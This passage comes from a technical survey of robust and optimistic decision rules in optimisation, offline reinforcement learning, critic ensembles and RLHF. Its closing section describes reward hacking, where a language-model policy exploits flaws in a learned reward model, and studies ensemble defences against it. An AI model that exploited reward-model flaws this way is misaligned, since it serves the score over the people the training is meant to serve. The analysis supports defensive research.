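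With d scenarios, the probability of disappointment is at most (n+1)^d·e^(−rn) for every n. This bound is loose in small samples. With two scenarios and 100 records, the planner needs r = 0.12 to bring the bound to 5%, whereas r = 0.03 would be enough for the exponential term alone.

The theorem concerns the forecast, not the reward the planner earns, and its radius r stays fixed as data accumulate. Suppose one action succeeds with probability 0.9, for a reward of 1, and another always pays 0.85. At r = 0.05 the forecast for the first action settles at 0.78, so the planner takes the second action however many records there are, and loses 0.05 per step. Van Parys and colleagues show that the forecast falls below the mean reward by an amount roughly proportional to √r times the standard deviation of the rewards. A fixed r therefore penalizes risk as well as ambiguity. A planner who accepts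 a constant 5% chance of disappointment can let r shrink towards zero as data accumulate, which eliminates this loss.

### Beating the empirical optimum

Gotoh, Kim and Lim (2021), in *A Data-Driven Approach to Beating SAA Out-of-Sample*, study whether a robust or an optimistic decision earns more than the empirical optimum (also called sample average approximation, or SAA) when rewards are smooth and strictly concave in the decision. They use a single parameter δ for both rules. A positive δ gives the robust decision, which guards against distributions near the empirical one, and a negative δ gives the optimistic decision. At δ = 0 the decision is the empirical optimum, and it changes smoothly as δ moves away from zero.

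Let F(x) be the true expected reward of decision x, and let x*(δ) be the decision that the rule would make with unlimited data. With n records the actual decision scatters around x*(δ). Since F is concave, this scatter lowers the average reward:

average reward ≈ F(x*(δ)) − V(δ)/(2n)

V(δ) is larger when the decision varies more from one dataset to the next and when F curves more sharply. The two terms respond differently to δ. Because x*(0) is the top of F, a small move away from it costs only an amount of order δ², say bδ². V usually changes in proportion to δ, so V(δ) ≈ V(0) − ρδ. The gain over the empirical optimum is therefore about

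ρδ/(2n) − bδ²

For small δ the first term dominates, so unless ρ is zero, some small δ of the right sign does better than the empirical optimum. If ρ is positive, the robust rule makes the decision steadier and a slightly robust decision is better, while a slightly optimistic one is better if ρ is negative. The best δ is ρ/(4bn) and the gain is ρ²/(16bn²), so doubling the number of records cuts the gain to a quarter.

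Gotoh and colleagues illustrate this with a shop that buys stock at 9 per unit and sells it at 10, with unsold stock worthless. Demand is usually a little above 250 units, but one time in ten it falls below 250, by 60 on average. They drew 5,000 datasets of 30 records each. The empirical optimum earned 189 on average, no robust decision did better, and the best optimistic decision earned 193.

The size of this gain is doubtful. With these parameters, the best possible order is 250 units, which earns 190.9 on average, so the figure of 193 must contain simulation error. Also, the shop's reward has a kink where the order equals demand, so it does not meet the theorem's smoothness condition.

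Optimism also has a drawback that does not depend on the sign of ρ. Gotoh and colleagues measure how fast the expected reward falls as the worst case starts to shift probability toward bad scenarios. For smooth divergences, this sensitivity is proportional to the variance of the reward over the records, because a decision whose rewards vary widely loses more when bad scenarios become more likely. Near δ = 0, sensitivity decreases linearly in δ, so a slightly optimistic decision is always more sensitive to model error than the empirical optimum, and a slightly robust one is always less sensitive. If δ is of order 1/n, optimism raises the average reward by an amount of order 1/n² and the sensitivity by an amount of order 1/n.

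The planner must also estimate the sign of the best δ from the same records. Gotoh and colleagues tested this in the inventory example by resampling the data. The estimate had the right sign in 49% of trials with 15 records, which is no better than chance, and in 88% with 30 records.

### Why large samples remove the gain

*On the Impossibility of Statistically Improving Empirical Optimization* (Lam, 2021) appears to contradict this result. It proves that in large samples no robust, optimistic or regularised decision improves on the empirical optimum if the problem is smooth and the number of records is large relative to the number of decision variables.

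The argument is simplest with one decision variable. A data-driven decision misses the true optimum by about Z/√n + λK. The first term is sampling error, where Z is normal with mean zero and variance s². The second is the shift caused by a penalty of size λ, and K gives its direction. If h is the curvature of the objective, the lost reward is

gap ≈ ½h·(Z/√n + λK)²

with an average of ½h(s²/n + λ²K²). If λ shrinks faster than 1/√n, the penalty makes no difference to the leading term. If λ shrinks more slowly, the shift dominates and the gap is much larger than without it. If λ = a/√n, the average gap grows by a factor of 1 + a²K²/s², which is 25% when K = s and a = ½. The penalty pushes the decision in a fixed direction while the sampling error is equally likely to go either way, so the push aggravates the error as often as it corrects it. Lam's theorem covers the whole distribution of the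 gap. Anyone who dislikes large gaps at least as much as small ones prefers the empirical optimum or is indifferent.

The two results are compatible because they concern different orders of magnitude. Lam compares gaps of order 1/n. Gotoh and colleagues found a gain of order 1/n², which is too small to appear in Lam's leading terms. It arises because δ changes the spread of the sampling error. Lam acknowledges that a penalty of order 1/n can lower the average gap by an amount of order 1/n², but points out that it also adds random variation of order 1/n^(3/2), which outweighs the improvement.

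Neither theorem covers an MDP with ambiguous rewards, because its objective is linear and its best policy is usually at a corner. If the best corner is clearly better than the others, a small enough penalty does not change the policy. In the running example, a robust planner with an L2 ball takes only action 1 when θ is below 0.1. As records accumulate and θ shrinks, the robust and nominal policies become identical.

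### When the records contain outliers

These results assume that the records come from the distribution that the planner will face. Jiang and Xie, in *Distributionally Favorable Optimization*, argue for the best-case rule when some scenarios distort the problem, focusing on those that make the cost of some decisions very large or infinite. For example, if a warehouse network cannot meet demand in one extreme scenario, every plan may have infinite expected cost. The robust rule puts even more weight on that scenario, while the best-case rule moves weight away from it.

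Several standard methods for estimation with outliers are best-case rules. Suppose a planner estimates a reward from the records 0.9, 1.0, 1.0, 1.1 and −9 by choosing the value with the smallest average squared error. With equal weights, the estimate is the mean, −1.0. If the weights can vary, with at most ¼ on any record, the optimistic rule puts all the weight on the four records near 1.0 and returns 1.0. This is the long-established method of least trimmed squares. The robust rule puts the maximum weight on −9 and returns −1.5.

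The same mechanism discards real disasters as readily as recording errors, so the optimistic rule is useful only if the planner has reason to think that the records overstate the extreme scenarios. Jiang and Xie also propose combining a best-case set to handle outliers with a worst-case set to handle sampling error. They warn that the worst-case set must not be too large.

Best-case rules are also harder to compute in these problems. In an MDP, the formula r̂·x + θ‖x‖∗ gives the best case of a single policy directly. Jiang and Xie show in their complexity paper that computing the best case of even a single first decision can be NP-hard if the planner makes a second decision after seeing the scenario. In their construction, n uncertain numbers ξᵢ and n later choices yᵢ all lie between −1 and 1, the choices must satisfy Σ wᵢyᵢ = 0 for given whole numbers wᵢ, and the cost is Σ ξᵢyᵢ. The cost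 can be as low as −n only if every yᵢ is 1 or −1, which means the wᵢ split into two groups with equal sums. Deciding whether such a split exists is NP-complete.

The experiments test mixtures of the two rules on a supply problem. Eight facilities stock a product before 20 customers reveal their demand. Each unit of unmet demand costs 10 and each leftover unit costs 1. On average, 5% of the planner's 45 training scenarios come from a more variable outlier distribution. No scenario may receive a probability above 1/37.8, so the best case ignores the costliest 16% of scenarios and the worst case ignores the cheapest 16%. A mixed-integer program found the best-case decision in about 33 seconds, whereas a direct formulation had not finished after an hour.

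Jiang and Xie scored each decision by the quantiles of its cost on 100 test sets. Demand had the same variance as in training in one test and twice that variance in the other. The table shows the midpoints of the intervals they report, where lower is better, for different weights on the best case in the Hurwicz criterion.

| Weight on best case | Median cost, same variance | 90% quantile, same variance | Median cost, doubled variance | 90% quantile, doubled variance |
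|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (robust) | 1827 | 1836 | 1828 | 1847 |
| 0.2 | 1772 | 1781 | 1773 | 1825 |
| 0.4 | 1771 | 1781 | 1773 | 1825 |
| 0.6 | 1766 | 1776 | 1768 | 1914 |
| 0.8 | 1763 | 1773 | 1765 | 1986 |
| 1 (optimistic) | 1757 | 1776 | 1760 | 2126 |

The fully optimistic decision has the lowest median cost in both tests. At the 90% quantile, a weight of 0.8 is best when the variance stays the same, and weights of 0.2 and 0.4 are best when it doubles. The median cost of full optimism is about 4% lower than that of the robust decision, but its 90% quantile is 15% higher when the variance doubles. A planner could not have picked the best weight from the 45 training scenarios alone, because the best weight depends on how the variance changes and which quantile matters. The results come from a single type of problem with one small sample size, so they do not support a general default weight.

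### Pessimism in offline reinforcement learning

In offline reinforcement learning, an agent learns a policy from recorded trajectories and cannot collect more. Each record shows the reward only for the action taken, so some actions have many records and others few or none. In *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?*, Jin, Yang and Wang (2020) propose pessimistic value iteration, which subtracts a confidence width from each backup, whereas optimistic algorithms add one as an exploration bonus.

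They explain the benefit by splitting the loss of a learned policy in two. Let ι(s,a) be the true backup for a state-action pair minus the value that the algorithm assigned to it, so that a negative ι means the algorithm overrated the pair. If the policy always takes the action with the highest assigned value, its loss is at most

(sum of ι along the best policy's path) − (sum of ι along the learned policy's path)

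where both sums are averages over possible paths. The second sum causes trouble because the learned policy depends on the same data as the errors, and tends to seek out pairs with a negative ι. Jin and colleagues call this spurious correlation. If the algorithm subtracts a width Γ that is at least as large as the estimation error, ι always lies between 0 and 2Γ. The second sum can then no longer add to the loss, which is at most twice the total width along the best policy's path.

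If only the rewards are uncertain, the occupancy vectors give the same result in one line. Let w be the vector of confidence widths, x* the best policy, and x̂ the policy that maximises (r̂ − w)·x. If every true mean lies within its width of the estimate,

r·x* − r·x̂ ≤ r·x* − (r̂ − w)·x̂ ≤ r·x* − (r̂ − w)·x* ≤ 2w·x*

Pessimism here is the robust rule with a separate interval for each state-action pair. Its bound depends only on the pairs that the best policy visits. This was a weakness for an agent that can explore, but it is an advantage with fixed data, because poor actions that the data cover badly do not loosen the bound.

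Suppose one good action has a true mean reward of 1.0 and 100 records, and ten poor actions each have a true mean of 0.5 and one record. Single rewards have a standard deviation of 0.5. The nominal rule picks a poor action 82% of the time, because the highest of the ten noisy records often exceeds 1.0. Subtracting two standard errors from each estimate, as a pessimistic planner does, reduces this to 3%. An optimistic planner who adds two standard errors almost always picks a poor action.

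Earlier guarantees typically required the data to cover every state-action pair, or everything that any policy might visit. Jin and colleagues assume only that the data come from the MDP in question, and the policy used to collect them may change along the way. But their guarantee is useful only if the data cover the best policy's path well. In linear MDPs, where rewards and transitions depend linearly on known features, they prove that no algorithm can improve this dependence on coverage, except by factors of the number of features and the horizon.

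*Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning* (Rashidinejad et al., 2021) expresses this requirement as one number, C*. For each state-action pair, divide the share of time the best policy spends on the pair by the pair's share of the records; C* is the largest of these ratios. With one state and N records, the best action appears in at least N/C* of them, so the pessimistic planner's loss shrinks like √(C*/N). In the earlier example with 100 records of action 1 and one of action 2, C* is 1.01 if action 1 is best and 101 if action 2 is best.

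In large problems an agent has to estimate values with a function, such as a neural network. *On the Complexity of Offline Reinforcement Learning with Q\*-Approximation and Partial Coverage* (2026) proves that coverage of the best policy does not then guarantee efficient learning, even if the available functions include the true optimal values and backing up any of these functions gives another one in the set. The data leave a set of plausible value functions, and there may be no policy that does well under all of them. The paper therefore adds a measure of how hard it is to make a robust decision given the functions that remain.

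### Which criterion favours pessimism

Xiao, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *On the Optimality of Batch Policy Optimization Algorithms*, question whether these guarantees single out pessimism. They consider one state and k actions, where action i has nᵢ records, and rules that pick the action with the highest value of

r̂ᵢ + α/√nᵢ

The rule is pessimistic when α is negative, optimistic when α is positive, and nominal, or greedy, when α = 0. The minimax criterion measures each rule by its expected loss on the problem that is worst for it. For every α within a confidence range, this loss is at most of order 1/√(min nᵢ), up to logarithmic factors, and no rule can do much better. The pessimistic, greedy and optimistic rules are therefore all nearly minimax optimal.

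The least recorded action determines the worst case. If the mean of action 2 may be off by 0.5 and action 1 is well known, a pessimist loses 0.5 when action 2 is better by that much, and an optimist loses 0.5 when it is worse by that much. The planner cannot tell from the records which is true.

The rules still behave differently on particular problems. The pessimistic rule does well if at least one good action has many records. The optimistic rule does well if every action worse than some good action has many records, which keeps the worse actions from looking promising. In simulations with 100 actions, Xiao and colleagues found that the pessimistic rule was best when the records concentrated on the best or the tenth-best action. The optimistic rule was best when the records rarely included the top action, or the top ten, but often included the rest.

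The condition for pessimism is easier to meet. Suppose m of the k actions, chosen at random, have unlimited records and the others have one each. Xiao and colleagues show that the loss bound for the pessimistic rule is lower than the one for the optimistic rule with probability at least 1 − m!(k−m)!/k!. This is ½ for two actions but 99.6% for ten actions with m = 5. This result compares bounds rather than actual losses, but their simulations show the same pattern. With two actions, each rule was best on half of the problems, and as the number of actions grew, the pessimistic rule was best on nearly all of them.

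A stricter criterion requires a rule to be nearly as good as possible on every problem, as KL-UCB is for an agent that keeps acting. Xiao and colleagues prove that no rule meets this criterion when the data are fixed. Suppose two actions differ by three standard errors of the estimated difference. The greedy rule picks the wrong one with probability 0.13%. A rule that takes action 2 only if its estimate leads by one standard error fails with probability 0.003% if action 1 is better and 2.3% if action 2 is better. A rule with the same bias toward action 2 has these probabilities reversed. No rule can match both biased rules on the problems where each fails less often, and the ratio between their failure rates grows without limit as records accumulate. An agent that can still act corrects such a bias by exploring.

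The criterion that does favour pessimism weights each problem by how hard it is to estimate the best action's value when we know which action is best. Under this criterion, a rule's loss should be small when the records describe the best action well, but can be large when they do not. Xiao and colleagues prove that the pessimistic rule's loss exceeds this difficulty by at most a factor of order √(log n), where n is the total number of records. The greedy and optimistic rules can exceed it by any factor. For example, suppose a good action has a mean of 1.0 and 100 records, and a poor one has a mean of 0.5 and a single record. The typical error in the good action's estimate is 0.05, and the greedy rule loses 0.08 on average. With 10,000 records of the good action, the error falls to 0.005, but the greedy rule still loses 0.08 because its estimate for the poor action still relies on a single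 record.

This criterion suits records from people who mostly chose well, such as experienced doctors, because the best action then tends to appear in many records, but it is a poor fit when the records come from a bad policy that rarely tried that action.

If the planner trusts a prior, the conclusion changes again. *On-Policy and Off-Policy Learning for Large Action Spaces* (2026) proves that the greedy policy, which takes the action with the highest posterior mean, has an average loss under the prior no higher than that of any other policy, including a pessimistic one. This is because, given the data, no other action has a higher expected reward. The posterior mean already lowers high estimates that rest on few records, much as pessimism does. Suppose true means vary around 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.25. A single record of 1.3 then gives a posterior mean of only 0.66, while 100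 records averaging 1.0 give 0.98. Subtracting a width as well could only lower the average reward. Pessimism protects a planner whose prior may be wrong, or who has to guarantee a result on each problem rather than on average.

### When the environment changes after the data

The guarantees so far treat ambiguity as a shortage of records. If rewards or transitions differ between the time of recording and the time of use, a second source of ambiguity remains however many records there are. A planner can include both in the radius:

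θ = (sampling error, which shrinks like 1/√n) + (possible shift, which stays the same)

Suppose the mean rewards in the running example may shift by up to 0.15 in L2 distance after the planner collects the data. With 50 records per action, the sampling error is about 0.1, so θ = 0.25 and the robust policy takes action 1 in 65% of steps. This share rises to 75% with 10,000 records per action and to 77% with unlimited records. Without a shift, it would reach 100% after a little over 50 records. More records of the same kind also do not help the planner choose the allowance for the shift. That choice requires records from different periods or places, or knowledge of what might change.

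Robustness to a shift in the rewards does not increase the number of records needed. The worst-case value of a policy is r̂·x − θ‖x‖∗, so an error in r̂ changes it by as much as it changes the nominal value. The same data therefore estimate both equally well. However, robustness reduces the reward the planner earns if the shift never happens.

Transitions are different, because the worst case changes which states matter. For χ² sets of radius σ, *ORVIT* cites a near-optimal result for a planner who can sample any state-action pair at will. To get within ε of the best worst-case value, the planner needs about

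SA(1+σ)H⁴/ε² samples

where S and A are the numbers of states and actions and H = 1/(1−γ) is the effective horizon. An ordinary MDP needs about SAH³/ε². With S = 10, A = 4, H = 10 and ε = 1, that is 40,000 samples for the ordinary MDP, 420,000 at σ = 0.05 and 800,000 at σ = 1. The formula gives 400,000 even at σ = 0, where the robust problem is the ordinary one. Most of the extra cost at small radii therefore comes from the analysis and not from the problem itself.

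For KL sets and fixed data, *ORVIT* cites a bound of order S²C*H⁴e^H/(σ²ε²), where H is here the number of steps in an episode and C* measures coverage. The factor e^H is about 22,000 at H = 10 and 485 million at H = 20. The bound is also loose for small sets, since it grows without limit as σ approaches zero.

For an ordinary MDP, it is enough for the records to cover the states that the best policy visits under the recorded transitions. A robust planner also needs the value of states that are rare in the records but common in the worst case, and an offline planner cannot collect more data on them. If a robot slips in 0.1% of moves, there is a 37% chance that 1,000 recorded moves contain no slip. With a KL set that limits KL(Q,Q̂), the planner would then act as if the robot could never slip, however large the radius.

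## Controlled experiments: simulated tasks, neural-network agents and language models

Theorems bound how much a rule can lose on the hardest problem in a class. In a simulation, the experimenter knows the true rewards, so they can score every policy and measure how much a rule loses on particular problems. Planners in practice don't know the true rewards, so the results are useful to them only to the extent that the simulated ambiguity resembles the ambiguity they face.

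### Planning from a sample of rewards

Ruan and colleagues compared five models on two MDPs. In each test, the planner knew the transition probabilities, saw 100, 200, 300, 400 or 500 draws of the whole reward vector, and then chose a policy. They scored the policy by its mean return and its value at risk at thresholds of 5%, 10% and 15%, scoring each model 100 times at each sample size. They used cross-validation to select the settings of every model except the classical robust MDP.

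| Model | What the planner maximises | Settings tried |
|---|---|---|
| Robust rule for the mean | worst-case mean over an L2 Wasserstein ball | θ = 0, 2, …, 18 |
| Chance-constrained MDP | a quantile of the return | five thresholds, up to the one used for scoring |
| Return-risk model | weighted average of worst-case mean and worst-case quantile | the same five thresholds, five weights w from 0 to 1 |
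| BROIL | weighted average of mean and CVaR over the samples | five weights, thresholds of 5%, 10% and 15% |
| Classical robust MDP | return under the worst rewards in a 99% confidence ellipsoid | none |

The chance-constrained model also stands in for its distributionally robust version, since ambiguity only changes the threshold.

The first MDP is random, with 10 states, 10 actions and γ = 0.95. Each state-action pair has a mean reward drawn from a normal distribution centred on 50 or 90, and a standard deviation drawn from one centred on 3 or 18. The planner may therefore have to choose between a high, noisy reward and a lower, steadier one.

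The other is the machine replacement problem of Delage and Mannor, the factory example from the quantile derivation. It has 50 states, and in each state the manager either repairs the machine or leaves it alone. Transitions are deterministic, γ is 0.8, and the rewards are independent and normal. Ruan and colleagues changed the problem so that the planner must learn the reward distribution from samples.

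The return-risk model was best or tied for best in every comparison. In the random MDPs, the robust rule for the mean earned a much higher average than the chance-constrained model, which did better on value at risk. The return-risk model also had a higher value at risk than BROIL. The classical robust MDP was too conservative and performed poorly on every measure in most instances. Ruan and colleagues plot the median and the 5%–95% range of these results, which shows the ranking more clearly than the size of the gains.

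The experiment's design partly explains the ranking. At w = 0 the return-risk model is the chance-constrained model, so it can do worse only if cross-validation picks bad settings. The classical robust MDP had no settings to tune, and its uncertainty set was very large. An ellipsoid that contains a normal vector of 100 rewards with 99% probability extends 11.7 standard deviations in every direction, so the planner deducts at least 11.7 standard deviations from the mean return, although deducting 2.33 would be enough to guarantee a return with 99% probability. A smaller set might have done much better.

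The tests also provide little evidence about robustness of the mean within the return-risk model. A single θ sets the size of both of the model's balls, and the experimenters chose θ through the adjusted threshold. With a Gaussian reference distribution, the thresholds they tried correspond to θ of at most 0.06. In the random MDPs, this lowers the worst-case mean return by at most 1.2, while typical returns are well over 1,000. The model's robustness therefore comes almost entirely from the stricter quantile.

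Ruan and colleagues interpret their method's advantage over BROIL as evidence for distributional robustness and for using VaR rather than CVaR. But the true rewards were normally distributed in both problems, which favours a method that fits an elliptical distribution to the data. BROIL uses the raw samples directly, so with 100 samples and a 5% threshold, its CVaR is the average of only the five worst. BROIL might outperform their method if the rewards were skewed.

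The method for generating the random MDPs also gives any two rewards a correlation of about 0.89. Splitting visits evenly between two state-action pairs whose rewards each have a standard deviation of 18 therefore lowers the standard deviation only to 17.5, compared with 12.7 if the errors were independent. A plain L2 penalty encourages spreading visits regardless of the correlations, which may explain why the robust rule for the mean did badly on value at risk in these MDPs.

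Every draw also includes the rewards of all 100 state-action pairs, so the results don't apply directly to offline records, in which some actions appear often and others rarely.

Ruan and colleagues derived the optimistic model but did not test it. Their experimental design would not have suited it, because the planner chooses one policy and never observes the results. A useful test would let the planner observe new rewards and replan, so that what it learns from optimistic choices could improve its later ones.

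They also timed their first-order algorithm against MOSEK, a commercial solver, on the return-risk model.

| States and actions (each) | MOSEK, seconds | First-order algorithm, seconds | Gap to MOSEK's value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0.60 | 2.79 | under 0.1% |
| 70 | 5.58 | 4.81 | under 0.1% |
| 100 | 25.50 | 19.98 | 0.2% |
| 130 | 93.54 | 66.17 | under 0.1% |
| 160 | 444.06 | 168.34 | 0.4% |

With 160 states and 160 actions, the first-order algorithm took 168 seconds, compared with 444 seconds for the other method. When the numbers of states and actions both rose from 100 to 160, the first-order algorithm's running time grew 8.4-fold, while the number of state-action pairs grew 2.6-fold and the number of transition probabilities 4.1-fold. Each update takes little computation, but that alone does not determine the total running time.

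### How critic ensembles express the two rules

A robot with continuous joint angles has too many states for an occupancy vector. In actor-critic methods, one neural network, the critic, estimates the long-run return Q(s,a) of each action, and another, the actor, learns to choose actions with high estimates. Training moves the critic towards a target:

reward + γ × (the critic's estimate for the next state and action)

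Because the actor favors actions with high estimated values, the optimizer's curse biases every target upward. These errors also compound. If selection adds a bias of b to each next-step estimate, the total bias approaches γb/(1−γ), which is 99b at γ = 0.99.

The usual remedy is to train several critics from different random starting weights. Their disagreement then serves as a rough confidence width. Taking the lowest estimate for each state-action pair is the robust rule over a finite set of value functions, applied to each pair separately, and taking the highest is the optimistic rule. Many methods use a formula that covers both:

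estimate = mean of the critics + κ × disagreement

Negative values of κ are pessimistic and positive values are optimistic. With two critics and disagreement |Q₁ − Q₂|, taking the minimum is equivalent to setting κ = −½, and taking the maximum is equivalent to setting κ = +½. For example, if the critics' values are 10 and 8 for action A, and 9.2 and 9.0 for action B, taking the minimum selects B (9.0 against 8), while taking the maximum selects A (10 against 9.2).

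The width measures uncertainty only as well as the critics' disagreement does. Critics that learn from the same data can make the same mistake, and then neither the robust nor the optimistic rule detects it.

TD3 (2018) used the minimum of two critics in its target, and soft actor-critic (SAC) also used that minimum to train the actor. Such uniform pessimism can leave an agent exploring too little. In 2019 Ciosek and colleagues proposed Optimistic Actor-Critic, which guides exploration by the critics' mean plus a manually tuned multiple of their standard deviation. Tactical Optimism and Pessimism (Moskovitz and colleagues, 2021) switches between preset degrees of optimism and pessimism during training, using a bandit algorithm to learn which works best.

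### What the best setting depends on

Recent experiments have found no single best degree of pessimism. *Noisy-Space Policy Gradient for Diffusion Policies in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains agents on fixed data with a lower-confidence-bound critic. The agents performed well over a broad range of pessimism, best at moderate values and worse at either extreme. Adding critics helped at first, but the gains soon levelled off.

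*Stochastic Actor-Critic* (2026) tested five levels of pessimism with four ways of using dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training. Sensitivity to pessimism varied between environments, possibly because some have sparser or noisier rewards. The method's penalty depends on randomness in the returns, so it measures risk rather than ambiguity.

*SHAPO* (2026), a method for exploring without breaking safety limits, compares two ways to set the radius δ over the course of training. One keeps δ fixed, and the other uses

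δ = z²/(2n)

where n counts the state-action pairs experienced so far and z is the normal quantile for a fixed level of pessimism. With the formula, δ collapses as n grows. With a fixed δ of 0.001, the implied z is 1.4 after 1,000 pairs and 14 after 100,000, so the agent becomes steadily more pessimistic. Both schedules clearly beat the baseline on PointGoal1, a simulated navigation task. The best level was hard to predict because pessimism also changes what the agent explores. If sampling error were the only problem, δ should shrink with the data, but a neural network also makes errors in states that it has rarely visited.

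Werge, Wu and colleagues (2025) report the most detailed numbers in *Adaptive Ensemble Aggregation for Actor-Critics*. Their method, AEA, learns one κ for the critic's target and another for the actor during training. They ran it on 14 simulated movement tasks for 300,000 steps, with ten critics, 20 critic updates per step and ten random seeds. For each method they averaged the middle half of the final returns. The table compares AEA with two fixed rules on six of the tasks. REDQ uses the lower of two randomly chosen critics in the target and the mean for the actor, and SAC-N uses the lowest of all ten critics.

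| Task | AEA | REDQ | SAC-N |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid | 5376 ± 87 | 5404 ± 61 | 5341 ± 124 |
| Ant | 4744 ± 260 | 4828 ± 398 | 1 ± 1 |
| HalfCheetah | 9661 ± 395 | 8678 ± 813 | 5425 ± 191 |
| Walker2d | 4652 ± 267 | 4749 ± 170 | 1035 ± 830 |
| Hopper-stand | 935 ± 16 | 109 ± 268 | 0 ± 1 |
| Quadruped-walk | 947 ± 14 | 932 ± 16 | 112 ± 90 |

SAC-N, the fully pessimistic method, uses the lowest of ten critics' estimates. It almost matched the best method on Humanoid but failed completely on Ant, and its return was less than a quarter of AEA's on nine of the 14 tasks. The lowest of ten noisy estimates tends to lie much further below their mean than the lower of two, and the difference compounds through the training targets. SAC was competitive with two critics and one update per step, so the right amount of pessimism also depends on the ensemble size and the number of updates per step.

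AEA had the highest return on ten of the 14 tasks, in a comparison that also included two methods without large ensembles. Some differences are within the noise. On Hopper-hop, for example, AEA scored 86 ± 75 and REDQ scored 54 ± 81. Werge and colleagues did not run Optimistic Actor-Critic or Tactical Optimism and Pessimism because a 2025 method called USAC had already outperformed both.

The κ values that AEA learned show how the best setting changes during training. The critic's κ soon became negative, while the actor's usually stayed near zero or became positive, and both varied considerably between tasks. An agent can therefore use a pessimistic target to keep errors from compounding and an optimistic actor to explore, much as *ORVIT* collects data optimistically to learn a robust policy.

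This pessimism does not protect against a worst case. In the theory of Werge and colleagues, the critic's κ settles where it cancels the average bias:

κ = −(average overestimate)/(average disagreement)

If the mean of the critics is 3 too high and they differ by 6 on average, κ is −½. If there is no bias, κ is zero, however much the critics disagree. The convergence proof holds only for |κ| < (1−γ)/(γL), where L is the most that the disagreement can change when no critic changes by more than one unit. For ten critics L is 1.11, so at γ = 0.99 the proof holds only for |κ| below 0.009, and support for larger values has to come from experiments.

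Optimistic estimates can also help train a robust agent. *UACER* (2025) trains an agent against an adversary and gives it an upper-confidence-bound estimate from several critics. Its experiments compare this estimate with three pessimistic ones: the minimum, the mean minus a penalty that grows during training, and the mean minus a penalty that shrinks. More critics did not always help. In a sparse-reward version of Cartpole-Swingup, a task of swinging up a pole on a cart, one base algorithm received almost no reward even with the optimistic estimate.

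In nearly all of these benchmarks, the simulator supplies the exact reward. The critics' estimates differ because of limited data and imperfect networks, not because of uncertainty about what the reward should be. Evidence from physical machines is scarce, although Werge and colleagues cite work in which REDQ performed well on complex hardware.

### Robust agents in altered simulators

Other experiments train an agent in one simulator and test it in a changed one. Cui, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *DR-SAC*, train on fixed data and treat the transition probabilities as ambiguous within a KL ball of radius δ. They assume that rewards stay the same, since the analysis for rewards is similar. The worst-case value of the next state is

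the maximum over β ≥ 0 of −β log E[exp(−V/β)] − βδ

where V is the next state's value and the expectation uses the training transitions. Solving this for every state-action pair would be slow, so a network learns to predict the best β. A second network generates possible next states, because the records usually contain only one next state for each pair. DR-SAC also takes the minimum over several critics, so it guards against estimation error and against changes in the environment separately.

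In LunarLander, a simulated landing task, DR-SAC averaged 240 when engine power changed by 20%, while every other method fell below 180. When power fell by 30%, it earned 9.8 times as much as ordinary SAC. The gain was far smaller in HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, where DR-SAC scored above 6,300 against just under 5,950 when joint damping changed by up to half. The 9.8 ratio applies to only one task at one level of disturbance, and such ratios can become very large when the baseline's return is close to zero.

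On three tasks, training took 4 to 36 minutes, about twice as long as SAC. RFQI, an earlier robust method, took 93 to 238 minutes. RFQI also did badly in two environments before any disturbance. Cui and colleagues suggest that it may not have suited the way they collected the data, in which case the comparison there reflects the dataset as well as the robust rule.

All these results depend on the radius. Satheesh, Powell and Aggarwal (2025), in *Distributionally Robust Self Paced Curriculum Reinforcement Learning*, show the tradeoff on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. Agents trained with a small fixed radius failed under disturbance, and those trained with a large one were too cautious. Their method starts with a small radius and widens it as the agent improves. Each update pulls the radius towards a target and pushes it back in proportion to the average β, the rate at which the agent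 loses value as the radius grows. For ambiguous rewards, the corresponding rate as θ grows is ‖x‖∗.

Satheesh and colleagues report that their agent's returns under disturbance were 24.1% higher on average than those of the non-robust, fixed-radius and hand-scheduled agents. Their update rule stops changing the radius where the pull and the push balance, which is below the target radius whenever β is positive. Some of the gain over agents trained at the full radius may therefore come from training at a smaller radius.

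### Language models and learned rewards

When developers train a language model on human preferences, the true reward is itself unknown. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of responses, and a reward model learns scores that explain their choices. The standard assumption, the Bradley-Terry model, is that people prefer response A to response B with probability

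exp(r(A))/(exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B)))

The language model then acts as the policy and maximises

r̂ − β·KL(π, π_ref)

where π_ref is the model before this training. The KL penalty already gives some robustness. By the argument of Brekelmans and colleagues, it protects against a set of errors in which the score of a response y may be too high by up to β ln(1/π_ref(y)). With β = 0.01, a response that π_ref gives once in 100,000 samples can be overrated by at most 0.115, so a small β offers little protection.

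Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton studied what happens when a policy optimises such a score too hard. According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), performance under a stronger "gold" reward model eventually fell. This happened both in reinforcement learning and in best-of-n sampling, which generates n responses and keeps the one with the highest score.

Suppose true rewards are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the reward model scores 99% of responses correctly. The other 1% exploit a flaw in the model and score 10, although their true reward is −2.

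| Responses sampled | Chance that one exploits the flaw | Average true reward of the chosen response |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3% | 0.76 |
| 10 | 10% | 1.20 |
| 30 | 26% | 0.99 |
| 100 | 63% | −0.35 |

The average score keeps rising with n, but the true reward peaks and then falls, so someone who sees only the score cannot tell when to stop increasing n.

### Worst-case scoring with several reward models

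An ensemble of reward models can apply the robust rule here. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) describes three ways to combine the models' scores: the mean, the minimum (worst-case optimisation), or the mean minus a multiple of the variance (uncertainty-weighted optimisation). *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) gives the case for the minimum, which does not overrate a response as long as at least one model in the ensemble does not overrate it.

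Suppose five reward models each have a flaw that an independent, random 1% of responses exploit. The minimum of their scores overrates a response only if it exploits all five flaws, which has a probability of one in ten billion. If all five models share one flaw, the minimum still overrates the 1% of responses that exploit it.

*Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) reports that ensembles whose members have different pretraining seeds are more robust to optimisation than ensembles whose members differ only in fine-tuning. Even the more diverse ensembles do not eliminate reward hacking, because all members share some failures.

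Correlated errors explain why. If each member's error has variance σ² and any two errors have correlation ρ, the average of k members has an error variance of

σ²(ρ + (1−ρ)/k)

When the members' errors have correlation ρ = 0.8, averaging five members reduces the standard deviation of the error by only 8%, and averaging more can never reduce it by more than 11%. The standard deviation across members is only about 0.45σ, because it leaves out the error they share. A penalty based on disagreement between members is therefore too small.

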